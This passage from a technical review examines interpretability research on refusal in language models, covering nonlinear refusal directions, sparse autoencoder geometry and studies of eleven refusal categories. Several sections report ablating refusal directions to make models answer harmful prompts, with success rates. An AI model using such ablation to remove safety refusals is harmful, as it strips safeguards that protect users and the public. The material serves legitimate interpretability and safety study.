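Winninger uses a nonlinear classifier to search for refusal directions. It relies on a kernel, a measure of similarity between activations, and can therefore draw a curved boundary between harmful and harmless prompts. The method then finds the directions in which the classifier's score $f$ changes most, using the matrix

$$\widehat M=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla f(x_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^\top.$$

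The gradient $\nabla f(x_i)$ points in the direction of steepest increase in $f$ at activation $x_i$. The matrix's eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues span a flat subspace, even if the boundary inside it is curved.

The number of directions in this subspace doesn't measure nonlinearity. In the sign-flip example, the nonlinear readout $f(x)=(v\cdot x)^2$ has gradient $2(v\cdot x)v$, so the method would return only $v$. A model that refuses whenever any of three linear readouts exceeds a threshold could produce three directions without any curved representation of harm.

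In Qwen 3 8B, ablating one of Winninger's directions raised the rate of harmful answers from 0 to 20 per cent. Ablating three raised it to 62 per cent, and ablating five raised it to 73 per cent. Ablating the difference-in-means direction raised it to only 7 per cent. This is good evidence that one direction doesn't account for refusal in this model. Ablating up to ten random directions made no difference to the model's refusals, and its general knowledge score remained stable.

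The random directions may be too weak a control. Winninger starts the search from the direction of a linear classifier and the ten directions in which activations vary most. Every gradient of the kernel classifier is a combination of the directions already in its matrix, so the search stays within the space spanned by these eleven. Ablating a direction with high variance changes activations much more than ablating one chosen at random from thousands of dimensions. Random directions drawn from the same eleven-dimensional space would be a fairer control.

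Winninger also argues that diverse prompts require a nonlinear boundary. Linear classifiers on Qwen 3 8B activations exceeded 95 per cent accuracy on a mostly English dataset dominated by cybersecurity. They did much worse on 720 matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts in English, French, Chinese and Japanese. Llama Guard 3, a separate moderation model, scored 91 per cent on English pairs and about 82 per cent on multilingual ones. Winninger takes the gap between Llama Guard 3 and the linear classifiers as a sign of complex geometry.

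There are simpler explanations. Llama Guard 3 reads the prompts themselves and was trained separately, so it may have information that is missing from a particular layer of Qwen. The linear classifiers were trained on only 500 pairs in a space with thousands of dimensions. Matching the prompts also removes clues from topic and wording that may have made the narrower dataset easy to classify.

A fair comparison would train linear and nonlinear probes on the same activations, then test both on a different kind of prompt. Winninger compares the kernel with a linear probe at one layer, but only by cross-validation within a single dataset, so the prompts don't change in kind. Husieva and Alvarez test linear directions on new prompts and conversations but don't include nonlinear probes. If the probes have enough data, the results of a fair comparison should depend on how the model represents harm.

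| Representation of harm | Linear probe trained on several contexts | Nonlinear probe trained on the same contexts |
|---|---|---|
| One steady direction | Works, including in new contexts | Works, but has no clear advantage |
| A different direction in each context | Works in the training contexts, but can fail in new ones | Same result |
| One direction with its sign set by context | Works poorly even in the training contexts | Works, and can extend to new contexts that use the same direction |

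A linear probe's poor performance on new data is therefore evidence of a nonlinear code only if a nonlinear probe does better on that data. The comparison needs unfamiliar prompts because a nonlinear probe can also outperform a linear one on familiar data by learning quirks of the dataset. Even if it does better on unfamiliar prompts, an intervention is needed to show that the model uses the information.

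### Whether refusal or harm is irreducible

None of the studies discussed so far shows a circle, or any other irreducible feature, for refusal or harm. They don't report running the separability and mixture tests of Engels and colleagues on either concept, so whether such features exist remains an open question.

Several of the findings would not be examples of irreducible multidimensional features even if they held up. If over-refusal has a separate direction for each task, and each prompt involves only one task, the points form a mixture, which makes the feature reducible. The same applies to separate directions for types of harm that rarely occur together. The basic sign-flip code lies on a line, so it isn't multidimensional. The version with a perpendicular context direction consists of two independent features if the labels and contexts are balanced, although reading harm from them requires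 a nonlinear step.

Days of the week also have an obvious reason to form a circle, since Sunday leads back to Monday. Harm has no comparable cycle. Its severity runs from mild to extreme, so a line or an open curve is a more natural guess, and if the points lie close to a straight line, one dimension is enough. An irreducible harm feature would more likely involve properties that depend on each other systematically, such as the severity of a request and the user's apparent intent. A researcher could look for one by varying the two independently in matched prompts, so that any dependence between the coordinates came from the model rather than the choice of prompts.

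## How a sparse autoencoder represents a multidimensional concept

If a model represented harm as an irreducible feature, an SAE could reconstruct it in several ways, and the SAE's individual latents would look very different in each. The simplest case is a circle, which we can work out by hand.

### A circle worked by hand

Take points spread evenly round a circle of radius one, and an SAE with $n$ latents whose decoder directions are evenly spaced in the circle's plane. Suppose that only one latent can be active at a time. For a point at an angle $\varphi$ to the nearest decoder direction, the best activation is $\cos\varphi$, which leaves a squared error of $\sin^2\varphi$. The angle is never more than $\pi/n$, so the average share of squared length lost is

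$$\frac{n}{2\pi}\int_{-\pi/n}^{\pi/n}\sin^2\varphi\,d\varphi=\frac12-\frac{n}{4\pi}\sin\frac{2\pi}{n}.$$

The loss is about 18 per cent with four latents, 5 per cent with eight and 1.3 per cent with sixteen. Each doubling cuts it to roughly a quarter, but it never reaches zero. Getting below 1 per cent takes 19 latents, and below 0.1 per cent takes 58.

If two latents can be active at once, four latents, one for each direction along the two axes, can reconstruct every point exactly. For example, a point at 30 degrees is about 0.87 times the positive direction of the first axis plus 0.5 times the positive direction of the second.

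The sparsity budget, or how many latents can be active at once, determines whether the latents span the circle or divide it into segments. With one active latent, each latent represents a segment, which a researcher could label "early in the week", for example. With two, each latent is active over half the circle, and both activations are needed to determine the position.

Even with a large enough budget, a penalty on the sum of the activations can favour more latents than necessary. If $n$ latents are evenly spaced around a unit circle and the two nearest latents rebuild each point exactly, their activations add up to $\tan(\pi/n)/(\pi/n)$ on average, which falls as $n$ grows.

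| Latents | Squared length lost with one active | Squared length lost with two active | Average sum of activations with two active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18.2% | 0 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 5.0% | 0 | 1.05 |
| 16 | 1.3% | 0 | 1.01 |

The sum keeps falling as latents are added, even though four were already enough for a perfect reconstruction. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) found the same thing when they trained ReLU SAEs with this penalty on points from a circle (*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*). Dividing the circle among more latents slightly reduced the total loss, and it could take dozens of latents for the loss to level off.

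### More dimensions

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove general versions of both results. Let a feature occupy an $m$-dimensional subspace, and let its points have length $r$. If at most $k<m$ latents can be active for it at once, then rebuilding every point to within a small error $\varepsilon$ requires at least

$$n \ge C\left(\frac{r}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(m-k)/k}$$

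latents, where $C$ doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$. For a circle with one active latent, the exponent is 1. For a five-dimensional feature with one active latent, it is 4, so halving the permitted error multiplies the bound by 16. With four active latents, the exponent is only a quarter, and with five, a basis of five directions is enough. (The proof allows negative activations, which a real SAE can't have.)

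The bound assumes that the feature fills at least a small patch of its subspace in every direction. A curve that winds through five dimensions doesn't, so it could need far fewer latents.

Their second result is that, with a penalty on the sum of activations, adding almost any other direction in the subspace to a basis that already spans it lowers the average loss. This assumes that the points have equal length and are spread evenly in all directions, and that every point gets the best possible activations. Dalili and Mahdavi note that the result doesn't show that TopK SAEs will also end up with surplus latents.

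In one experiment, researchers trained TopK SAEs on artificial activations with known subspaces and counted the latents that supplied 90 per cent of the reconstruction within each subspace. With an L0 of 64, a 16-dimensional feature involved about 32 latents, or two per dimension, as expected if each axis had one latent for each direction. Halving L0 to 32 raised that feature's count to about 647 and made the reconstruction worse. Four-dimensional features stayed at about eight latents at both settings. Lowering L0 therefore fragmented the higher-dimensional feature first, so an SAE could represent simple concepts compactly while breaking up a complex one.

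### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues, who model activations as sums of points on a few manifolds, give names to these outcomes. An SAE *captures* a manifold if one small, fixed group of latents rebuilds every point on it. If the manifold lies in an $m$-dimensional flat subspace, the group $S$ may contain at most $m$ latents, and it must satisfy

$$\Big\lVert x-\sum_{j\in S}a_j(x)\,d_j\Big\rVert\le\varepsilon\qquad\text{for every point } x \text{ on the manifold.}$$

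The number of latents needed to capture a concept depends on the dimension of the subspace it spans. A helix is a one-dimensional curve, but it spans three dimensions, so capturing it takes three latents.

The alternative is *tiling*, in which latents respond to particular regions of the manifold. Tiling has two forms. In *shattering*, the regions barely overlap, so moving along the manifold turns one latent off as the next turns on. In *dilution*, several latents fire at every point and neighbouring points share many of them, but no small group accounts for the whole manifold. The number of latents is then often at least ten times the dimension. The circle with one active latent at a time is an example of shattering. If it had sixteen latents and four or five fired at each point, it would be an example of dilution.

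The definition of capture allows only two latents for a circle, but an SAE needs at least three because it can't subtract latents. An SAE could therefore represent a circle with about as few latents as its design allows and still not meet the definition.

The same problem affects the theorem that Bhalla and colleagues prove about when capture happens. It has three conditions:

- The dictionary contains $m$ latents whose decoder directions span exactly the manifold's subspace.
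- No two decoder directions in the dictionary are too similar. Their absolute cosine similarity must stay below $1/(2m-1)$, which is 0.33 for a circle and 0.2 for a helix.
- The reconstruction error on the manifold is small.

Under these conditions, an idealised procedure for choosing activations captures the manifold with an error proportional to the reconstruction error. Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge that a trained encoder may fall short of this procedure. The procedure can also use negative activations. Without them, a dictionary needs at least three latents in a plane to cover a whole centred circle. Any three directions in a plane include two with an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.5, so such a dictionary always breaks the second condition.

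The theorem also assumes that the dictionary contains a compact set of directions and nothing else that resembles it. Under that assumption, sparse coding will find the set. Whether training produces such a dictionary is an empirical question.

### A test with known shapes

Bhalla and colleagues first used artificial data whose structure they knew. They made six versions each of eight kinds of shape (circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat discs and line segments), placed these 48 manifolds at random in a 128-dimensional space, and scaled them to the same average size. They formed each data point by adding points from four of the manifolds, then trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents, allowing between 3 and 25 to be active at once.

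To score capture, they picked the few latents whose decoder directions best explained a manifold's contribution, then measured how much of the contribution's variance those latents' actual activations could reconstruct on their own. Capture is compact when the score is near 1 with as many latents as the manifold has dimensions.

With very few active latents, the SAEs split the manifolds across groups of latents that also represented other manifolds. With more, a compact set of latents covered each manifold. With too many, redundant latents fired at every point, diluting the manifolds. So allowing more active latents doesn't guarantee that an SAE will capture a manifold, because the extra latents can overlap.

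The best number of active latents is less clear. Bhalla and colleagues report that capture peaked with about four. But the 48 manifolds average 2.6 dimensions each, so rebuilding four of them exactly should take about ten or eleven active latents. With only four, each manifold gets one, and this setting cuts a circle into pieces. The statistical traces of the groups were clearest with about 8 to 16 active latents, which fits the dimension count better.

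A similar experiment by some of the same researchers suggests that the type of dictionary matters too. In *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), a TopK SAE recovered about 53 per cent of the variance of each shape's contribution, while dictionaries whose basic units are small groups of directions recovered 93 to 97 per cent.

### Five architectures on a language model

For real activations, Bhalla and colleagues used layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They trained SAEs of five designs on 500 million tokens of text: a standard SAE with a penalty on the sum of activations, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. BatchTopK fixes the average number of active latents across a batch of tokens, and Matryoshka SAEs learn several nested dictionaries. The SAEs had 32,768 or 65,536 latents, and Bhalla and colleagues analysed only the SAEs that explained more than 85 per cent of the variance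 in the activations.

None of the SAE designs captured the manifolds compactly. As Bhalla and colleagues included more latents, the share of a manifold's variance they could reconstruct kept growing, levelling off only when the number of latents was well above the manifold's dimension. Latents can't have negative activations, which could explain a need for up to twice as many latents as dimensions. But the plots of individual latents also point to dilution, because they show smooth, overlapping peaks that each cover part of a manifold. For calendar years, which form a helix, most SAEs had some latents that fired once every ten years, tracking the final digit, and others that carried information about the decade.

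The temperature manifold shows how this can mislead someone who reads latents one at a time. Goodfire's plain-language account of its research, *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, describes a latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" that fires at one end of the manifold and another, about extreme heat, that fires at the other. Both labels are accurate, but a researcher who had only the labels would probably list two concepts and not realise that the model represents them on one continuous scale. This pair alone would not be a case of dilution, because even a straight line needs two latents if it runs both ways from the origin.

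Bhalla and colleagues tested nine manifolds: colours, temperature, age, geographical location, days of the week, years, formality, sentence length and political bias. None concerns refusal or harm. They also appear to have used the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, not the chat version that its developers trained to refuse. The finding of dilution therefore applies to refusal only by analogy, and the analogy holds only if refusal or harm has more than one dimension.

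The method would be easy to adapt to harm. Most of the manifolds came from prompt templates that vary one quantity, such as "Today it's {f} degrees Fahrenheit outside". A template that varied the severity of a request in small steps, while keeping the topic fixed, would give comparable activations for harm.

### Finding the groups

If an SAE spreads a concept over many latents, researchers have to work out which latents belong together. Engels and colleagues grouped latents by the similarity of their decoder directions, which worked for days and months. This method should work best when the directions are closely spaced around a circle. Neighbouring directions have a cosine similarity of 0.92 if there are sixteen evenly spaced latents, but they are perpendicular if there are only four. Perpendicular directions can't be used to tell whether two latents belong to the same circle or to two unrelated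 features.

Bhalla and colleagues therefore look at when latents fire and ignore where they point. They record only whether each latent is active ($s_i=+1$) or inactive ($s_i=-1$) on each token, and fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe interacting magnets:

$$p(s)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}\,s_i s_j+\sum_i h_i\,s_i\Big).$$

The number $h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ fires. The coupling $J_{ij}$ describes how the firing of latents $i$ and $j$ is related once the state of every other latent is known. It is positive if they tend to fire together, negative if they tend to exclude each other, and zero if neither gives any further information about the other.

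Ordinary correlation lacks this last property. Suppose that a latent for snow and a latent for wind speed both fire mostly in weather reports, and that a third latent represents weather reports themselves. The snow and wind latents will be correlated across the whole text. But if neither helps predict the other once we know that the passage is a weather report, their coupling is zero.

The signs of the couplings should also indicate how the SAE represents the manifold. Under capture, the latents fire together, so the couplings within the group are positive. Under shattering, the latents exclude one another, so the couplings are negative. Dilution gives a mixture, but so would the four latents that cover a circle two at a time, because opposite latents never fire together. On the scale that Bhalla and colleagues use, which runs from −1 for all negative to +1 for all positive, this group would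 score about 0.33. A mixed score is therefore weak evidence of dilution unless the group also has many more latents than the manifold has dimensions.

A comparison of the Ising couplings with four other measures used nine latents, the top three each for colours, days and temperature. The couplings separated the three concepts clearly, as did a simpler measure, the probability that one latent fires given that another does. Similarity of decoder directions and correlation between activation strengths both failed to separate them. These results, from a small sample, support using firing patterns instead of directions, but they don't show that the Ising model improves on the simpler measure.

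Bhalla and colleagues then ran the full procedure on a BatchTopK SAE with 32,768 latents and an average of 64 active. They used an algorithm to divide the latents into groups with strong couplings, positive or negative, and kept only the groups whose activations varied in just a few dimensions. The procedure recovered temperature, colours and political bias as separate groups without labelled examples. It also found a manifold they had not been looking for, which represents uncertainty in scientific writing, from precise measurements to rough ones.

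They still call this kind of recovery unreliable, because latents that respond to several concepts make the couplings harder to identify. Rare concepts would be even harder to recover. A dictionary of this size has over 500 million pairs of latents, and if two latents each fire on one token in a million, even a very large sample of text will contain few tokens that reveal how they interact. A search for a harm manifold would probably need text with many more harmful requests than ordinary web text.

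### The reply to critics of sparse autoencoders

Bhalla and colleagues use dilution to answer several criticisms of SAEs. They start from the premise that an SAE with low reconstruction error must have preserved the shape of the activations. The shape is spread across groups of latents, so researchers can't see it when they inspect the latents one by one.

SAEs are criticized because two of them trained on the same activations learn different latents. Bhalla and colleagues argue that different starting points should lead to different latents, because there are many equally good ways to divide up a curved surface. They have some evidence for this. The decoder directions of their SAEs matched poorly across designs, but the activations matched well when compared only at points on a particular manifold.

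Critics also complain that steering with a single latent is often ineffective or unpredictable. If the latent covers a small patch of a curve, adding more of it pushes the activation off the curve in a straight line, into a region the model may never have encountered. A third complaint is that automatic labels for latents are often poor, as we would expect if each latent represents a fragment with no meaning of its own. Bhalla and colleagues didn't test either explanation against alternatives, such as latents being badly trained or not used by the model.

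The reply also depends on how good the reconstruction is. Many of their SAEs left 12 to 15 per cent of the variance unexplained. The reconstruction may preserve a common concept such as colour almost intact, but it could miss a rare one entirely with little effect on the average error. Even if the reply is right, a single latent may misrepresent the concept, which is a problem for safety researchers who rely on individual latents. Goodfire still considers SAEs useful if people interpret latents in groups.

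### Common manifolds and rare features

An SAE has a limited number of latents, so those that tile one concept are not available for another. Michaud and colleagues treat training as a problem of allocation. If feature $i$ occurs with probability $p_i$ and the SAE devotes $n_i$ of its $N$ latents to it, the total loss is

$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i),\qquad \sum_i n_i=N,$$

where $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss on that feature. This assumes that each latent serves only one feature and that the features occupy perpendicular subspaces, which Michaud and colleagues accept as simplifications.

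One latent is enough to represent a feature that is simply on or off, and a second adds nothing. If all features were like this, the best SAE with $N$ latents would use one for each of the $N$ most common features, and a larger SAE would always learn rarer ones.

A manifold can go on absorbing latents. Suppose that the loss on each feature falls as $n^{-\beta}$, and that the frequency of the $i$th most common feature falls as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. If $\alpha<\beta$, the number of features discovered still grows in proportion to $N$. If $\beta<\alpha$, it grows only as

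$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}.$$

For example, with $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.05$, an SAE with ten times as many latents would learn only about five times as many features. A single manifold can cause this problem. In a simulation where the most common feature was a manifold with a small $\beta$ and all the others were on or off, an SAE with 100 million latents learned only 3 million features and used the other 97 million latents on the manifold.

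Whether this happens in practice depends on the shape of real manifolds. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on hollow spheres, where every point is the same distance from the origin, the SAEs could use at least 10,000 latents on the higher-dimensional spheres before the loss levelled off. They measured a $\beta$ of about 0.05 for spheres of six to eight dimensions. But when the distance varied from 0.5 to 2, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension, as though the SAE had learned one latent for each direction along each axis.

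The encoder probably explains the difference. For a latent to respond only to a narrow arc of a circle, its threshold must be high enough that only points near the latent's direction exceed it. If the points vary in length, long ones exceed the threshold over a wide arc and short ones may never exceed it, so the latent can't pick out a fixed arc. The proof by Dalili and Mahdavi avoids this problem by assuming the best possible activations for every point.

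Michaud and colleagues think varying length is the more realistic case, since features usually vary in intensity. The circles that Engels and colleagues found in GPT-2 do vary in this way. Michaud and colleagues call this variation probably the strongest argument against the worry that manifolds crowd out other features. The variation also makes it harder to explain the dilution in Llama as a way of reducing the loss on each manifold separately. Some of the dilution may instead come from latents that serve several concepts at once, which the allocation model leaves out.

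Evidence from trained SAEs is limited. Michaud and colleagues studied Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, and found that the firing frequency of latents fell with rank at slopes of −0.74 and −0.57 in two of them. They suggest this means an $\alpha$ of roughly 0.5 to 0.7, but in their formula the slope is $-(1+\alpha)$, which would make $\alpha$ negative. They also looked for latents with nearly identical decoder directions, a sign of fine tiling. Few latents in the Gemma SAEs had a very close neighbour. In some SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour with a similarity above 0.97, but in the one SAE they examined closely, those neighbours never fired. Near-duplicates were more common in SAEs trained on Inception-v1, an image model, but these could be redundant copies. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs suffer from the problem.

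No one has applied this analysis to harm, so what follows is inference. Requests for help with a particular kind of attack are presumably very rare in the general web text that many SAEs are trained on. Suppose that a harm concept needs one latent, and that some manifold is a million times as common. If we ignore the sparsity penalty, how many latents would the manifold take before the harm concept got its first?

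| How the loss on the common manifold falls | Latents it takes first |
|---|---|
| Levels off at two latents per dimension (a circle with points of varying length) | about 4 |
| As for a circle with one active latent | about 190 |
| As $n^{-0.05}$ | about 30,000 |

In the first two cases, a large SAE would have plenty of latents left, unless there were thousands of such manifolds. In the third, one manifold would use up almost all of a 32,768-latent dictionary. The SAE would then have to either leave the harm concept out of the reconstruction or rebuild it from latents for more common things, such as chemistry or software.

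Training SAEs of increasing size on the same activations would show why an SAE lacks a latent for a rare harm. If latents for rare harms appeared steadily as the dictionary grew, a missing one would usually mean the SAE was too small. If the new latents mostly subdivided common concepts, a larger SAE would help very little, and adding harmful requests to the training text would make more sense.

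## What sparse autoencoders find inside refusal

No experiment on refusal closely matches those on colours, days and temperature, but several research groups have looked for refusal latents in existing SAEs. The most detailed of these studies covers many kinds of refusal.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) collected eleven categories of prompts from four public datasets. Seven concern safety or content policy: general harm, hate speech, help with crimes, inappropriate topics, unqualified professional advice, a second mixed set of safety concerns, and a set designed to test over-refusal. The other four contain requests that a model can't sensibly fulfil because they treat it as a person, need abilities it lacks, leave out essential information or have no definite answer.

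For each category, they computed a difference-in-means direction from 32 prompts in that category and 32 benign ones, at a token just before the model's reply. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two categories' directions was highest for hate speech and help with crimes (0.92) and lowest for incomplete requests and over-refusal (−0.06). It averaged 0.71 among the seven safety categories, 0.64 among the other four, and 0.42 between the two groups. Sampling noise can't explain these differences, because directions computed from separate samples of the same category had similarities of about 0.97 or more.

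How much the directions have in common is less clear, because all the categories except over-refusal used the same pool of benign prompts, which by itself makes their directions more alike. If each category's average activation were as far from every other category's as from the benign average, any two category averages would form an equilateral triangle with the benign average, and their directions would have a cosine similarity of 0.5. The shared part could be refusal or anything else that sets the benign prompts apart.

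The over-refusal category had its own benign prompts, which may be one reason for the −0.06. The category's name is misleading. Its direction appears to contrast unsafe prompts with safe ones that resemble them, since the dataset contained only 23 safe prompts that the model had refused.

The directions could also differ because the prompts cover different topics, so Joad and colleagues rewrote prompts to invite another kind of refusal while keeping the topic. They rebuilt the directions from the rewritten prompts and used them to steer Gemma on 50 harmful prompts. The direction from safety prompts rewritten as requests beyond the model's abilities raised the number of refusals citing such limits from 6 without steering to 26. Three rewrites towards safety raised safety-style refusals from 26 to between 30 and 33, and the other two rewrites had no measurable effect. The directions therefore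 seem to reflect more than topic, although only one of the six rewrites had a large effect.

### Whether steering reveals a single control

Joad and colleagues steered three models along each direction and tested them on 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each group. At the strength they used for their main comparison, nearly every direction made Gemma refuse almost all the prompts, harmful or benign. They conclude that the directions act as one shared control over how often the model refuses.

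The similarity at that strength means little, because a model that refuses everything behaves the same way whatever made it refuse. Results at lower strengths are more informative. The table shows Gemma's refusal rates at points where different directions produced about the same amount of over-refusal.

| Direction | Steering strength | Harmful prompts refused (%) | Benign prompts refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
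| Hate speech | 30 | 98 | 65 |
| Help with crimes | 30 | 98 | 66 |
| Over-refusal set | 30 | 95 | 65 |
| Treating the model as a person | 60 | 100 | 66 |
| Unsupported requests | 60 | 95 | 69 |
| Indeterminate requests | 60 | 98 | 71 |

The safety directions needed about half the strength of the others, but all six produced much the same trade-off between correct and mistaken refusals. This supports the claim of a shared trade-off better than the saturated results do. However, Gemma was already refusing nearly all the harmful prompts in these results, so the directions had little room to differ. At the weakest strength, it refused only 20 to 29 per cent of the benign prompts, although it should have refused half without steering. This gap is unexplained, so comparing the directions with each other is more reliable than comparing them with the unsteered model.

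The design also favours finding a single control, because each test varies only the strength of one added vector and counts only refusals. Joad and colleagues tested every direction on the same mixture of prompts, so a direction that mainly increased refusals of prompts about hate speech could produce the same total as one that mainly increased refusals of prompts about crime. Breaking the results down by type of prompt would show whether the control is general.

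The wording of the refusals did vary with the direction. For each direction, Joad and colleagues had a language model classify the replies to 25 harmful prompts. The table gives the most common type and its share of the replies.

| Direction | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating the model as a person | Inability, 100% | Safety, 48% | Safety, 64% |
| Unsupported requests | Inability, 100% | Unclear request, 40% | Inability, 84% |
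| Incomplete requests | Unclear request, 76% | Unclear request, 60% | No refusal, 60% |
| Help with crimes | Safety, 88% | Safety, 92% | Safety, 100% |
| Inappropriate topics | Safety, 100% | Safety, 84% | Safety, 100% |

Depending on the direction, Gemma could reply to a request to steal money by saying that it has no body or that stealing is wrong. The effect was less consistent in the other two models. Even so, the directions carry information about why the model declines, which a count of refusals leaves out.

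### What ablation adds

The directions are not all interchangeable, because ablating them had different effects. In Gemma, ablating a category's direction made the model answer at most 14 per cent of the harmful prompts it had refused, and below 4 per cent for most categories. Ablating a direction that readily induces refusal may therefore do little to stop the model refusing.

The one-direction model used earlier to test refusal cones predicts this asymmetry. If a category's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.4 with the one direction that controls refusal, adding it produces 40 per cent of the full effect, but ablating it leaves 84 per cent of the refusal component. Weak ablation results for the separate categories therefore do not prove that the categories have separate mechanisms.

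Joad and colleagues provide better evidence because they used a more effective direction. When they ablated one safety direction in Gemma, the model still refused between 0 and 15 per cent of the prompts in the seven safety categories, but between 34 and 45 per cent in the other four. Refusals in those four categories seem to involve something that the safety direction doesn't capture. This limits the scope of the single direction that Arditi and colleagues found, but it doesn't contradict their results, because they tested refusals of harmful requests.

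Joad and colleagues also report that a direction built from prompts of all eleven categories removes refusals broadly, with success rates of 81 per cent in Gemma, 70 in Llama and 87 in Qwen. They take this as evidence of a common refusal component. But in their detailed results, those figures belong to directions built from other selections of prompts, which in Qwen's case came from a single dataset. The directions built from equal numbers of prompts from every category averaged 46, 38 and 35 per cent. A common component may well exist, but mixing the categories did not produce the high success rates.

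The results for Llama show how much such findings depend on where researchers measure a direction. In the first version of the paper, from February 2026, ablation had only a weak effect in Llama, which could have meant that refusal is spread over more directions in Llama than in Gemma. The revised version measures the direction at a layer selected by a search, and the same kind of ablation reduces refusal rates to 15 per cent or less in five of the seven safety categories. A poor choice of direction probably explains at least part of the earlier result.

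The Llama results remain somewhat uncertain. The model is listed as Llama 3 8B in the revised paper but as Llama 3.1 8B in the first version. The test prompts were ones Gemma had refused, so Llama may have answered some of them without any intervention. Llama's remaining refusals for safety concerns (43 per cent) and for the over-refusal set (30 per cent) could come from a second mechanism, or from a direction that still isn't quite right.

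### The shared core of latents

Joad and colleagues then used SAEs to explain how different directions could have such similar effects. For Gemma, they took existing SAEs with 16,384 latents at layers 9, 20 and 31. They scored each latent $j$ for each category $s$ by the difference between two firing rates,

$$\Delta_j^{(s)}=f_j^{(s)}(\text{harmful, refused})-f_j^{(s)}(\text{benign, answered}),$$

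where "harmful" stands for any prompt the model ought to decline. They made a list of the 1,000 highest-scoring latents for each category and counted the latents that appeared on all eleven lists.

| Layer | Shared latents, first version | Shared latents, revised version | Smallest overlap between two lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 591 | 878 | 787 |
| 20 | 517 | 893 | 767 |
| 31 | 421 | 882 | 731 |

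The revised counts of latents on all eleven lists can't be right if the pairwise overlaps are, because a latent on every list must also be on any two of them. At layer 20, for example, the lists for over-refusal and one set of safety concerns share only 767 latents, so at most 767 can be on every list. The lower counts from the first version are possible, and they fall with depth, which would suggest that the categories draw on more distinct latents in later layers.

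Even the lower counts are far above chance, since two random lists of 1,000 would share only about 61 latents. Joad and colleagues interpret this as a reusable core of refusal latents and a long tail of more specific ones. But a fixed list of 1,000 may inflate the core. The firing rates of all the latents add up to the average number active at that token. If that number is 100, any 1,000 latents fire on at most a tenth of the prompts on average. Some fire on nearly every prompt, so most of the others must fire even less often, and their scores may depend on just one or two prompts.

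Most of the lists share more than 80 per cent of their latents, although scores that noisy should produce different entries for different categories. Fewer than 1,000 latents may have had positive scores. The rest of each list would then be latents that scored zero, and software that breaks ties in a fixed order would pick mostly the same ones every time. The shared set of benign prompts could also raise the ranking of the same latents in most of the lists.

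The number of latents two categories share also has little to do with how similar their directions are. At layer 20, incomplete requests and over-refusal share 849 latents, although their directions are almost perpendicular. Safety concerns and help with crimes share only 789, although their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.89. The direction for safety concerns is on average the most similar to the others, but each of the other categories shares the fewest latents with safety concerns.

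Joad and colleagues call the cutoff at 1,000 a diagnostic, and they use only ten latents for steering. Shorter lists would test the core more strictly. Shuffling the labels that mark prompts as refused or answered, then rebuilding the lists, would too. If the shuffled lists overlapped nearly as much as the originals, the core would come mostly from the ranking method.

### Averaging latents into one direction

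Joad and colleagues steered with an SAE by averaging the decoder directions of a category's ten highest-scoring latents and adding the result to the activations. This increased refusals of both harmful and benign prompts. Random latents had a much weaker effect, so the chosen latents are related to refusal.

Averaging, however, strengthens whatever the latents share. Suppose that each of the ten directions combines a common direction $u$ with a specific direction $e_k$, all of length one and perpendicular to one another:

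$$d_k=0.5\,u+0.87\,e_k,\qquad \frac1{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}d_k=0.5\,u+0.087\sum_{k=1}^{10}e_k.$$

Each latent has a cosine similarity of only 0.5 with $u$, but their average has a similarity of 0.88, because averaging preserves the part they share and shrinks the parts specific to each latent. Averaging varied latents can therefore produce something close to a single refusal direction. Steering with the latents separately, or with several at independently chosen strengths, would preserve their differences.

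Some differences remain even after averaging. At a steering strength of 30 in Gemma, steering with the latents for unsupported requests made the model refuse 58 per cent of harmful prompts and 56 per cent of benign ones. With the latents for help with crimes, it refused 79 per cent of harmful prompts and 59 per cent of benign ones. The crime latents therefore increased appropriate refusals much more, with about the same amount of over-refusal. The SAE directions don't all follow the same trade-off at moderate strength, which counts against the idea that they form a single control.

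The Llama results are even stranger, because steering with the latents for help with crimes at one strength made the model refuse 98 per cent of benign prompts but only 55 per cent of harmful ones. The SAE came from Llama 3.1, so if the steered model was Llama 3, the SAE's latents may not have fitted it well.

### Latents that mean different things in different datasets

Joad and colleagues had GPT-4 label the most important latents based on the prompts that activated them most. Some labels changed with the dataset. GPT-4 labeled one latent as commissioned messages that harm the public when the prompts came from the combined data, but as unsupported types of media when they came from requests beyond the model's abilities. It gave another latent labels about missing attachments, malware, and transcribing audio.

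They call such latents polysemous, that is, having several meanings, and they could well be right. The SAE might have merged two features that the model keeps separate. But a labelling model can describe only the prompts it receives. If a latent responds to any request the model is likely to decline, its strongest examples will reflect the topic of the dataset, such as crime or impossible tasks. The latent would then get several narrow labels despite having one broad meaning. Dilution, in which latents cover overlapping parts of one surface, could also make the labels change.

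A researcher could first label the latent using a balanced mixture of both datasets, then compare how strongly it fires on matched prompts of each kind and test whether changing it has the same effect on both. If the latent helped the model decline malware requests but had no effect on how it responded to transcription requests, it would be less likely to have a single broad meaning.

"Capability" in these labels refers to the model's recognition that it can't do something, such as listen to a recording. Even a latent that really combines harm and inability is therefore not evidence that safety is entangled with skills such as mathematics or chemistry. Joad and colleagues didn't run a benchmark of general knowledge or reasoning. Their "accuracy" is the share of prompts that the model correctly refuses or answers, so their experiments can't show whether any of these latents supports useful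 skills.

### Latents for harm, for refusal and in reserve

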